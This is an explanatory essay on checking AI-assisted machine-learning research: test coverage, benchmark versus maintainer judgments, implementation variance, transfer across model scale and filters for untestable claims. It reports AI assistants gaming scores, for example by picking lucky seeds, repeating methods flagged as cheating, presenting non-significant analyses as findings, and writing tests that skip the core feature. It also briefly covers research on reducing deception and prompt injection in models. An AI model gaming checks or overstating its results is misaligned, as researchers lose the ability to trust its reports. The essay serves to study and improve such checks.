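Luu describes a counterexample in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Centaur, a chip maker where Luu worked, had no unit tests (tests of one small part at a time) and hardly any handwritten tests. About 1,000 machines ran tests constantly, mostly on newly generated random inputs, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is one engineer's account of a firm that employed as many testers as designers, but it suggests that the weakness Rainsberger identified lies in running a small, fixed set of integrated tests. Luu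 would fix this by continually generating different tests rather than replacing them with smaller ones, as Rainsberger would.

Neither approach replaces an ablation for research claims, because the programmers want to know whether each part does what its author intended. The new schedule could produce exactly the intended learning rates, pass every contract test and still fail to improve the model.

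### Which inputs, and what counts as passing

Many passing tests can still leave out the case that matters. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app for music fans that Claude Code largely wrote. Claude Code also wrote 154 end-to-end tests, which operate the whole app as a user would, including 33 for a feature called tour crews and 25 for song battles. None of the 154 submitted a post, which is what the app is for. The 11 tests in the file named after posts checked only that pages appeared on the screen.

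Other tests needed posts, so a helper function created them by calling the server directly, skipping the form that users fill in. Meiklejohn asked for a coverage measurement, which showed that the tests exercised 42% of the server's request handlers. He thinks the assistant wrote tests for whatever it had just built and never returned to the posting feature, which it had built weeks earlier. This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism would apply equally to an assistant that chooses the tests for its own research code.

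The criterion for passing can be too narrow as well. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged (accepted into the shared code) without further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

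That sample was tiny, the reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was a better test. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified.

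Maintainers are inconsistent judges, and accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. Even so, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, and the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models got one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review.

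On the evidence so far, newer models haven't closed the gap. In June 2026 Cognition, which sells a coding assistant, published a benchmark whose tasks and marking rules come from open-source maintainers. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that the best model then tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Some of its failures didn't affect how the program behaved. In one task, the model had to route all warnings through a new function. It did so for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function wouldn't have applied to those lines.

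How much a rejection for bad style matters depends on the claim. It does little to weaken the claim that a program trains a model in 57 minutes, but it does weaken the claim that an assistant can resolve half of a project's reported problems, which is how people tend to read a score of 50% on such tests.

In security work, a patch can pass the test and still leave the code unable to do its job. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. Many benchmarks count a bug as fixed if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. The newest Claude model in the study met that criterion about 90% of the time, but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61% of the time. One kind of false fix made the program reject any unusual input, which stopped the crash but also broke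 legitimate uses.

A failed test can also mislead. In one case in that study, an assistant wrote a correct fix and its own test, but the new test conflicted with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

### Another program for the same idea

Even a perfect ablation tests only one program. A researcher who reads that a schedule helps will probably write a new version of it and make choices that the original description left open. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, say that independent implementations of a fixed idea can change its ranking. They cite an earlier experiment by largely the same team, but the results of that experiment are more mixed than the claim suggests.

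For that experiment, *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) wrote each idea as a card that fixed the mechanism and left other choices to the programmer. AI assistants then wrote many programs from each card, 3,048 attempts in all, for 31 tasks of sorting table rows into categories. The accuracy of programs for the same idea typically had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Rerunning a program with new seeds would mostly have missed this variation, because between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran successfully had the same accuracy under all three seeds.

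The later part of the experiment compared reusing a winner's code with having an assistant write the idea again from the card. The team chose the winners on one portion of the data and measured them on another. In one set-up, which limited the assistants to a few calls to the model, the winning programs beat the baseline by 0.48 points on average, and fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by 0.10. In a second set-up, where the assistants worked more freely, the figures were 0.80 and 0.35. So in both set-ups, more than half of the average gain depended on the particular program and was lost when an assistant wrote a new one for the same idea.

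But a few tasks account for most of that difference. On the median task, reusing the code was better by only 0.02 or 0.03 points. In the freer set-up, counting only programs that a model judged faithful to their cards, the advantage fell from 0.33 points to 0.01 when the team removed one task.

The evidence on rankings is also modest. Independent implementations can change a ranking, but in this experiment they usually didn't. When the team compared different sets of programs for the same ideas, the preferred idea changed in roughly 12% to 17% of comparisons, even with each idea's score averaged over five programs. Some of those changes came from how the team broke ties. In the main tests, which were planned in advance, the team found no clear sign that averaging over several programs led to better choices of idea. The experiment covered only one family of models and small tables of data.

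Starting the whole project again adds more variation, because a new assistant may pursue a different idea. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight research runs that used the same model and starting point but got stuck for long stretches at substantially different scores. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, only 9 of 30 fresh attempts at one task and 16 of 30 at another reached the original result's level.

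A researcher with limited time has to choose between running one program again and writing another. In *The Implementation Lottery*, writing and checking a program took about 35 to 46 seconds, and each run took 12 to 14. With those times, running every new program once gave the most precise estimate of an idea's worth. Running each one twice would have been better only if writing and checking a program had taken about ten times as long as a run. In the training example, the assistant might write a new version of the schedule in a few minutes and then need an hour to train with it. If the claim is about the schedule in general, the researcher should spend the next hour on a new version, which also brings a new seed. If the claim is about this one program, the researcher should run it again.

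## Whether a result at one scale holds at another

Even if the learning-rate schedule saved time in every implementation, it might do so only in models with about 100 million parameters. Researchers try ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, and then have to judge whether the gain will hold in larger models. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computing budget, and a gain that holds as one of these grows may disappear as another grows.

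### Two curves that cross

Researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, a measure of its error when it predicts text. As models grow, the loss tends to fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards a floor. A common formula for this is

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, E is the floor, A is the distance above the floor at N = 1, and α sets how fast that distance shrinks. Suppose that, with N in millions, two training methods follow these curves:

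baseline: L = 2.0 + 4.0 N^(−0.30)

new method: L = 2.0 + 3.6 N^(−0.25)

At N = 1 the new method has the lower loss, 5.6 against 6.0. But its exponent is smaller, so its loss falls more slowly as the model grows. The two losses are equal when 4.0 N^(−0.30) = 3.6 N^(−0.25), which means N^0.05 = 4.0/3.6 and N = (4.0/3.6)²⁰, or about 8. At N = 100 the new method has the higher loss, 3.14 against 3.00.

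An experiment at N = 1 can't reveal this, however many seeds it uses. A rival method with the loss 2.0 + 3.6 N^(−0.30) would also have a loss of 5.6 at N = 1, but it would beat the baseline at every size.

| Parameters (millions) | Baseline | New method | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 4.55 | 4.38 |
| 16 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.14 | 2.90 |

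With two sizes, a researcher can see the new method's lead shrink from 0.40 to 0.09. But two sizes can't test whether the trend is a straight line, because a line fits any two points exactly. Suppose the researcher doesn't know about the floor and fits the simpler formula L = A·N^(−α) to the baseline's losses at N = 1 and N = 4. The curve passes through both points exactly, with α at about 0.19, and predicts a loss of 3.59 at N = 16. Measuring the loss at that third size, which is 3.74, shows that the formula is wrong. Testing a formula with two unknowns therefore takes at least three sizes. If the researcher also has to estimate the floor, three sizes determine the curve and a fourth is needed to test it.

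Extrapolation also magnifies noise. If the new method's measured loss at N = 4 were too low by 0.035, an error of less than 1%, the fitted exponent would be 0.26 instead of 0.25, and the predicted crossing would move from about 8 million parameters to about 14 million.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested on real models whether a trend fitted at two small sizes could predict the best setting at a larger one. The models had 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters (those the model uses for any one piece of text). The setting was the combined strength of the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The trend overshot the best value at the largest size by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Using the predicted value would have raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, while the two methods Xin was comparing differed by only 0.005 at that size.

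*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states as a general rule that experiments on small models alone can't show that their results extend to large ones, so larger experiments are needed to check. They are needed even when the trend is called a "scaling law", because people who use that name are usually claiming that the trend continues.

### Optimizers at several model sizes

The best-documented case of a gain that shrinks as models grow concerns optimizers, the rules a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters in response to its errors. The standard optimizer is AdamW, and many papers have reported alternatives that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. (They are not the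 Wen and colleagues at Anthropic.) They measured each alternative's speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the alternative used.

The fastest alternatives, such as Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, which would reverse their ranking. The experiment did not test this prediction, since 7 billion is nearly six times the size of its largest model.

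More training text increased the lead of the fastest optimizers, while more parameters reduced it. Muon did best with up to four times the standard amount of text for a model's size, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

Much of the originally reported speedup came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which matches the speedup reported for most of the alternative optimizers.

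Poor tuning at the larger sizes may also explain why the gains shrink. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each model size, using rules derived for each optimizer. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Small tuning mistakes matter because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the computing needed.

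The sequel to the 2025 benchmark, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Kaiyue Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the shrinkage is avoidable. It replaced the usual weight decay with Hyperball, a method that keeps the overall size of each block of parameters and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20% to 30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. The forecast of a crossing at 7 billion was about ordinary Muon, so these results don't refute it.

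Tuning can even reverse the trend across model sizes. Xin compared ordinary Muon with a version that reduces weight decay during training. When both used the same settings, the new version's lead shrank from 0.035 bits per byte at the smallest size to 0.024 at the largest. When Xin tuned each version separately, the lead was much smaller but grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The two comparisons lead to opposite forecasts for large models, and neither is safe, since the two larger sizes had one seed each and even the largest model was tiny.

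In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), one family of simple optimizers could beat AdamW on small models when each step used a large batch of text, but lost this advantage at 720 million parameters. Two other optimizers, MARS and AdEMAMix, kept a large lead.

Which optimizer does better also depends on what the researcher measures. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports tests on image-generating models of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time because Muon's steps take longer. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares models after fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular use. AdamW did better once the initial training had used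 enough text, and larger models reached that point with less text per parameter.

### Anthropic's trial on a production model

AI assistants can search continuously for improvements on small models, which makes it more urgent to know whether their discoveries hold for larger ones. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with one discovery from their weak-to-strong experiment. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

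Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers. The assistants, running on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 of the gap after another five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Some of the assistants picked lucky seeds or found other ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

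The researchers then retuned two leading methods and applied them, otherwise unchanged, to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the public announcement of the work, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging computer code, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. Both methods were still running on small models, so a change of data alone was enough to make one of them fail.

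Finally, the team tried estimating how likely each of the weak teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from the strong model's preferences, and training on corrected labels. They did this on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out test, which is within the noise.

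In the technical report, Wen and colleagues call this idea one of the top-performing ones and list its score on the original task as 0.78. Another idea scored 0.93, and the best scored 0.97. Many retellings still describe the 0.78 idea as the assistants' best. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method, and Anthropic's announcement calls it the most effective one. The team does not report trying the 0.97 idea in a production model, so the trial can't show that the assistants' best method fails there.

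Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the signal the idea depended on. When they asked Sonnet 4's base model which reply was better, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they had it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. They also see the result as a sign that the assistants' ideas exploit features of particular models and datasets, and so work elsewhere only if those features are present.

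The two experiments differed in model family, data and training system as well as model size, and the team tried only one idea. The trial is therefore weak evidence about scale itself, but it is better evidence against assuming that a high score on a 4-billion-parameter model will lead to a gain in a product.

A method that fails on small models may also work on larger ones. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on examples placed in the prompt, mostly failed in this experiment, and Wen and colleagues think the models may have been too weak to benefit from them. An assistant that searches only at small scale would discard such ideas, just as a researcher who tests only at N = 1 would reject the method that performs best at N = 100.

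### The August follow-up

Anthropic's next experiment had better results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes assistants that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five assistants running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and shared the results.

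To make narrow successes harder to achieve, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks at once and gave it zero if any one of the scores failed to improve. They also kept back a benchmark that the assistants never saw. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The gains also held when the team applied one leading method per behaviour to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size. The methods mostly reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations that nobody had used to choose them.

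A factor of 4.7 is a modest increase in scale. In the invented example, the new method is still ahead by 0.07 at N = 4.7, but it falls behind soon after N = 8. Chen and colleagues also used only one larger model for each behaviour, so their results show that the gains held at that size, but not whether they were growing or shrinking as model size increased.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When one team of assistants worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, lowering the score on the second. This may help explain why these methods transferred better than the idea from April, which came from a search on a single task, but the two experiments differed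 in too many other ways to be sure.

A monitoring program flagged 39 of the assistants' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the assistants again tried to profit from luck by repeating an earlier method in the hope of a better score. The team reported none of the 39. The check for damage to the models' other abilities was fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every drop was within the team's allowed margin of error.

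The follow-up also included a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint (a saved version) of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

Claude Sonnet 5 searched on the large model itself, so this did not test transfer as the April trial did. Searching at the target size avoids the need to extrapolate, for anyone who has the resources. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured by the same kind of audit that guided the search, so part of it may be luck. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and Anthropic notes that the ten behaviours were narrow compared with the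 problems of models in production.

### Making transfer part of the test

A benchmark can require an improvement to work in more than one setting. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) sets 140 tasks in which an assistant has to improve one component of a machine-learning system. Each task has at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. The final score is the geometric mean of the settings' scores, which for three settings is the cube root of their product. A method that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6, while one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0, although both have the same ordinary average.

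Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five assistants that attempted every task, averaging 36.0 out of 100. The best human methods that the team could reproduce averaged 42.6. Newer models have replaced all five assistants, so these scores are weak evidence of what assistants can do now.

Lyu and colleagues also had to decide how small an affordable test could be. They require existing methods to rank in the same order in the reduced setting as in the published results. This check catches settings that misrank known methods, but it protects less well against errors with a new method, whose loss may fall at a different rate from all the others.

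In a further experiment, the assistants could choose the size of the models they tested. The five tasks involved training language models with 345 million parameters. The assistants could run up to 20 tests, on models as small as 51 million parameters, using as much computing power in total as two full runs. More freedom mostly led to worse results, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Lyu and colleagues attribute the worse results to poor judgment about which experiments to run. The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from misleading results from small models and how much from assistants using the computing power badly.

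An assistant may also fail to notice when a result stops holding. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed an assistant that spent about ten weeks and a hundred experiments designing an image-recognition model. When they gave it a larger parameter budget and a harder dataset, some settings it had tuned earlier had the opposite effect. The assistant did not flag the reversal on its own. The dataset and model size changed together, so either could have caused the reversal, and this was a single project. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest making assistants recheck earlier decisions whenever the scale changes.

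### When small experiments are the right tool

Small experiments are enough when the claim is about small models. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to build the best language model that fits, with its training code, into 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight processors. More than 1,000 people took part, most of them using coding assistants, and OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. To win, an entry only had to perform best within those limits, so entrants did not need to show that their techniques would also help a model a thousand times larger.

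Small-scale results can also refute a sweeping claim. If an assistant reports that its schedule helps at every model size, a well-tuned comparison at 25 million parameters in which the schedule clearly loses is enough to disprove that. The same comparison would not count against the narrower claim that the schedule helps large models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are more useful for supporting claims about larger ones than their reputation suggests, if researchers tune them much more thoroughly than usual. They fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 settings at each size, no trend was visible, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 settings the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

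The reason is that small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A hasty comparison of small models may therefore mainly measure which method happened to get better settings. A thorough comparison is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one processor.

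Lourie and colleagues warn against relying on exact forecasts of loss, even after thorough tuning, because small errors compound. They recommend using small models to learn how a method's behaviour changes with size. They tried this on a question that had once occupied the field for years, that of where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a language model in a stable range. They found that putting these layers before each main operation works better as models grow.

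The same approach would suit the learning-rate schedule. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so if the text grows in step with the model, a model half the size needs a quarter of the compute. A run that takes 60 minutes at 100 million parameters would take about 15 minutes at 50 million and 4 minutes at 25 million, so adding both smaller sizes lengthens the experiment by only about a third. The researcher could tune both programs at all three sizes, with several seeds and a suitable target loss for each size, then write down the saving they expect at 200 million based on the trend. Runs at that size would take about four hours each and could prove the prediction wrong.

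## Filters that reject untestable or overbroad statements

A *testable claim* is one for which someone can say beforehand what result would count against it. Many sentences in research reports don't meet this standard. A prediction of how many minutes the schedule will save at 200 million parameters does, because a measurement could show that it is wrong.

A *filter* is a check that accepts or rejects a statement by a stated rule and is separate from whatever produced the statement. Some filters reject untestable statements. Others reject overbroad statements, which may be testable but go beyond the evidence. For example, an assistant that tried only one model size might write "our schedule helps at every model size."

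### Rewriting a claim until someone else can decide it

A statement is untestable if it lacks a comparison, a measure, a threshold, a scope, or a result that would count against it. "Our method is generally more robust" lacks all five. Suppose the method is the new learning-rate schedule, and that its author mainly wants to say that training still goes well when someone sets the learning rate badly. The author could repair the sentence one step at a time. (The peak learning rate is the highest value that a schedule reaches.)

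| What the step adds | The statement after it |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Our method is generally more robust. |
| A comparison | The new schedule is more robust than the old one. |
| A measure | Doubling the peak learning rate lengthens training by a smaller percentage under the new schedule than under the old one. |
| A threshold | The percentage is smaller by at least 10 points. |
| A scope | This holds for models with 100 million parameters, on each of three named text collections, on average over random seeds. |
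| A contrary result | The claim is false if, on any of the three collections, the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly below 10 points. It holds if all three intervals lie wholly above 10, and is otherwise undecided. |

The measure is the most important choice. "Robust" could also have meant that training times vary less from seed to seed, or that fewer runs fail, and each meaning needs a different experiment. "Generally" could have meant on average or on every collection, and the rewritten claim uses the second meaning. The threshold of 10 points is arbitrary, but without one the author could call a difference of 0.1 points a success.

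Anyone with the two programs could now check whether the claim is true. Suppose doubling the peak rate lengthens training from 60 to 75 minutes under the old schedule (25%) and from 57 to 63 minutes under the new one (10.5%). The difference is 14.5 percentage points, so the claim holds on that collection, provided there were enough runs to keep the interval above 10 points.

### Checking a proposal before anyone runs it

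Catching an untestable idea takes the least work before the experiment is run. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) presents Lit2Test, a benchmark that asks language models for research proposals. Each task supplies four related machine-learning papers that leave a question open. The model has to fill in six fields: the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could decide it, the one measurement that matters, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would refute it.

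In one task, two of the papers disagree about how a model should answer questions on long documents. One favours retrieving relevant passages in a separate step before reasoning about them, while the other reports that retrieving more text is enough. The better proposal gave the competing methods the same amount of retrieved text, tracked how often they made unsupported statements as that amount grew, and specified which outcome would refute its hypothesis. The weaker one specified no such outcome and exceeded the computing budget.

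Wang and colleagues collected proposals from four models on 200 such tasks and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. In 250 of the 1,200 pairs, its choice changed with the order or it called a tie, and the ranking leaves those pairs out. GPT-5.2 won 424 of its 600 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 347, GLM-5 won 118 and DeepSeek-V3.2 won 61. A second judge from a different company produced the same ranking. Newer models have since replaced all four. The scores are relative, so they show which model writes better proposals but not what share of any model's proposals a third party could decide.

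The benchmark's main purpose is to test whether models can name a refuting result, but this hardly affected the ranking. In 180 judgments that scored the proposals part by part, the judge saw a difference in falsifiability only 33 times, and falsifiability alone decided the outcome once. All four models could usually name a result that would count against their hypothesis. Their proposals differed more in how small and practical the experiment was, and in whether the measurement fitted the hypothesis.

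Wang and colleagues also deliberately damaged some proposals. The judge preferred the intact version in all 40 comparisons when the damage to the refuting result was obvious, but only about 54% of the time when it was subtle. A lab using such a judge as a filter would catch proposals with no real refuting result but miss many where the stated result only looks decisive. People may not do much better. Three computer science undergraduates who judged a sample agreed only weakly with one another, although their majority agreed with Gemini in 34 of 39 clear cases.

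Wu, Lu and colleagues (May 2026) used a stricter filter in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, which tested whether models can predict scientific advances. Each forecasting question needed a definite answer, so a language model screened the abstracts of published papers and kept only those with at least one verifiable and measurable outcome. Computational papers had to report a performance figure or a result on a recognised benchmark, and experimental papers had to report a measurable quantity. The filter rejected reviews and purely descriptive or speculative abstracts.

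GPT-4o then turned the abstracts into questions, and a model from another company, Grok-3, checked them. For yes-or-no questions it applied two main rules:

- *Faithfulness*: the statement must match a concrete claim in the abstract, including its conditions and quantities.
- *Verifiability*: the statement must be concrete enough for an objective yes or no, so vague or underspecified statements fail.

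Of 4,760 scientific events, 2,755 kept their yes-or-no question, which implies that these checks removed about 42% of the questions. This figure combines the two rules, and some questions may have failed because GPT-4o reworded the claim badly, not because the science was vague. The rate is still high for material that had already passed a filter for measurable results. People who reviewed a sample of 200 events agreed with 93.7% of the checker's decisions to keep a yes-or-no question. This is reassuring about the questions that were kept, but it doesn't measure how many good ones the checker rejected.

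### Rules that block the next stage

Once an experiment has run, a filter can compare the assistant's statements with what it did. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from August 2026 that works in three stages: choosing an idea, running experiments and writing the paper. The assistant can finish either of the first two stages only when a short program accepts its output, and no language model takes part in that decision. If the program rejects the output, the assistant receives the reason and continues until it passes or runs out of steps.

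The team ran the system on 36 public datasets, from seismograms to X-ray images. The table groups the main rules for those two stages and shows how often each rule sent the assistant back.

| Rule | What the assistant must do | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Weak analyses | Take any analysis that isn't statistically significant out of the paper, unless it is the headline result | 51 |
| Required fields | Fill in the hypothesis, the result that would refute it, the verdict, the key numbers and so on | 36 |
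| Headline | Name a headline result from among the analyses it ran and list it first | 9 |
| Sample size | Estimate how many decisive cases the data contain | 4 |
| Scope | State what the data cannot establish | 3 |
| Novelty | Avoid words such as "first" and "unstudied" | 2 |
| Multiple tests | Count every statistical test it ran, including those it dropped, and correct for that number | 1 |
| Provenance | Report only numbers that appear in a program's real output | 1 |
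| Other rules | Screen at least five ideas, cite evidence of novelty, inspect the raw data and so on | 8 |

The rules produced 115 rejections, and only four of the 36 runs got through both stages without one. The rules on weak analyses and headlines, which concern the selection of results, account for 60 of the 115, or 52%. Li and colleagues write that selection accounted for two thirds of all rejections, but in their own counts that is roughly true only of the experiment stage, at 60 of 87.

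Even the lower figure makes selection the most common problem. In 26 of the 36 runs, the assistant tried to present a non-significant analysis as a finding. By contrast, it only once reported a number that no program had printed. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which the numbers were honest and the conclusions poor. (A real number from the wrong experiment would pass the provenance rule.)

Many of the other rules check only that a field isn't empty. An assistant could write "the hypothesis fails if the data do not support it" as its refuting result, and the program would accept it. The instructions also tell the assistant what the rules require, so few rejections may mean that it followed the instructions, or only that it filled in every field. The number of rejections also doesn't measure how many bad claims the program accepted.

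Under the rule it applied most often, the assistant moved 67 analyses, about a fifth of those it ran, out of the papers and into the log. It is instructed to lead with its strongest supported analysis and to set aside any that failed, even the main test of its hypothesis. Li and colleagues present these rules as protection against inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, and correcting for every test does give some protection. But someone who reads only the paper will see mostly successes, so the filter adds to the selection problem. It would be safer to keep the failed analyses in the paper and label them as failures.

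### Turning claims into tests that a program can run

ARATest, released in October 2026, goes further by turning the claim itself into a program. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) adapts a software technique called property-based testing. A programmer states a rule that must always hold, such as that reversing a list twice restores it, and the computer tries the rule on many inputs. For a research claim, an AI assistant writes a *declaration* that specifies the quantities to compare, the cases to compare them on, the scope and the allowance for rounding. Ordinary code then checks the declaration against the paper's tables and reports that the claim holds, that the evidence violates it, or that the result is inconclusive.

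One claim in their collection shows why the scope has to be explicit. The claim is that, on four named datasets, a measure of how badly an image classifier errs predicts performance on unfamiliar images better than ordinary accuracy does. The correlations support this on all four. On a fifth dataset, which the claim explicitly excludes, ordinary accuracy is a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582. A test that covered every row of the table would therefore wrongly reject the claim.

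He and colleagues tried to write declarations for all 243 claims in 33 structured research records, most of them made from machine-learning papers.

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 32 | 13.2% |
| Violated | 8 | 3.3% |
| Inconclusive | 14 | 5.8% |
| No faithful test tied to evidence | 189 | 77.8% |

ARATest reached 22% of the claims and decided 16.5%. These rates may be lower for new papers, because the team designed its catalogue of tests using these same claims. Of the 189 claims it didn't reach, 123 needed some other method, such as a proof, and 16 lacked usable evidence. Another 49 had an unresolved meaning. They make up about one in five of all the claims, which is the closest figure here to an estimate of how many are too vague to test.

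ARATest caught some useful errors among the claims it did test. One paper reported that its method trained a language model 8.4 times as fast as a rival, but its table gives training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The authors confirmed this error and a similar one in another paper. However, four of the eight violations ARATest found came from mistakes in the structured records, not in the papers. In a separate test, He and colleagues planted 553 faults in the tables of two papers. ARATest found all of them, while a language model given the same evidence found 342.

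A violation is much more informative than a pass. The program saves the numbers that contradict the claim, so anyone can redo the calculation. A genuine counterexample permanently refutes a claim that covers every case, while a claim that passes could still fail on one more case. By default, ARATest recommends marking a claim as refuted when the reported evidence violates it, but it never upgrades a claim that passes.

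A claim can also pass because its declaration is easier to satisfy than the original sentence. In an early version with fewer kinds of test, reviewers accepted 18 of 24 declarations and withdrew five because those declarations had changed the claim, for instance by replacing a specific ratio with "greater than". An author could deliberately weaken a claim this way by leaving out the hard cases. The declaration would record the omission, but someone would have to notice it, and the reviewers in this project were AI models.

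The problem remains even with new experiments. He and colleagues also had assistants run published code to produce new evidence. In three of the four batches that passed for one paper, the assistant had reused a seed or data order that was already in the records, so those batches repeated an old result more than they tested the claim.

### Advice for people who believe they have a breakthrough

People who work alone with a chatbot have none of these filters. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025) on the online forum LessWrong, addresses people who became convinced during long conversations with a language model that they had made an important discovery. It argues that far more people have fooled themselves this way than have discovered anything, and it recommends three steps.

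The first takes a few minutes. The reader gives a written summary to a leading model that hasn't seen the conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off, and decides beforehand how much weight to give its answer. Using the suggested prompt, the reader asks whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether someone might have been misled. The reader doesn't mention being the author, since models tend to reassure authors. If the answer is critical, the reader shouldn't take it back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

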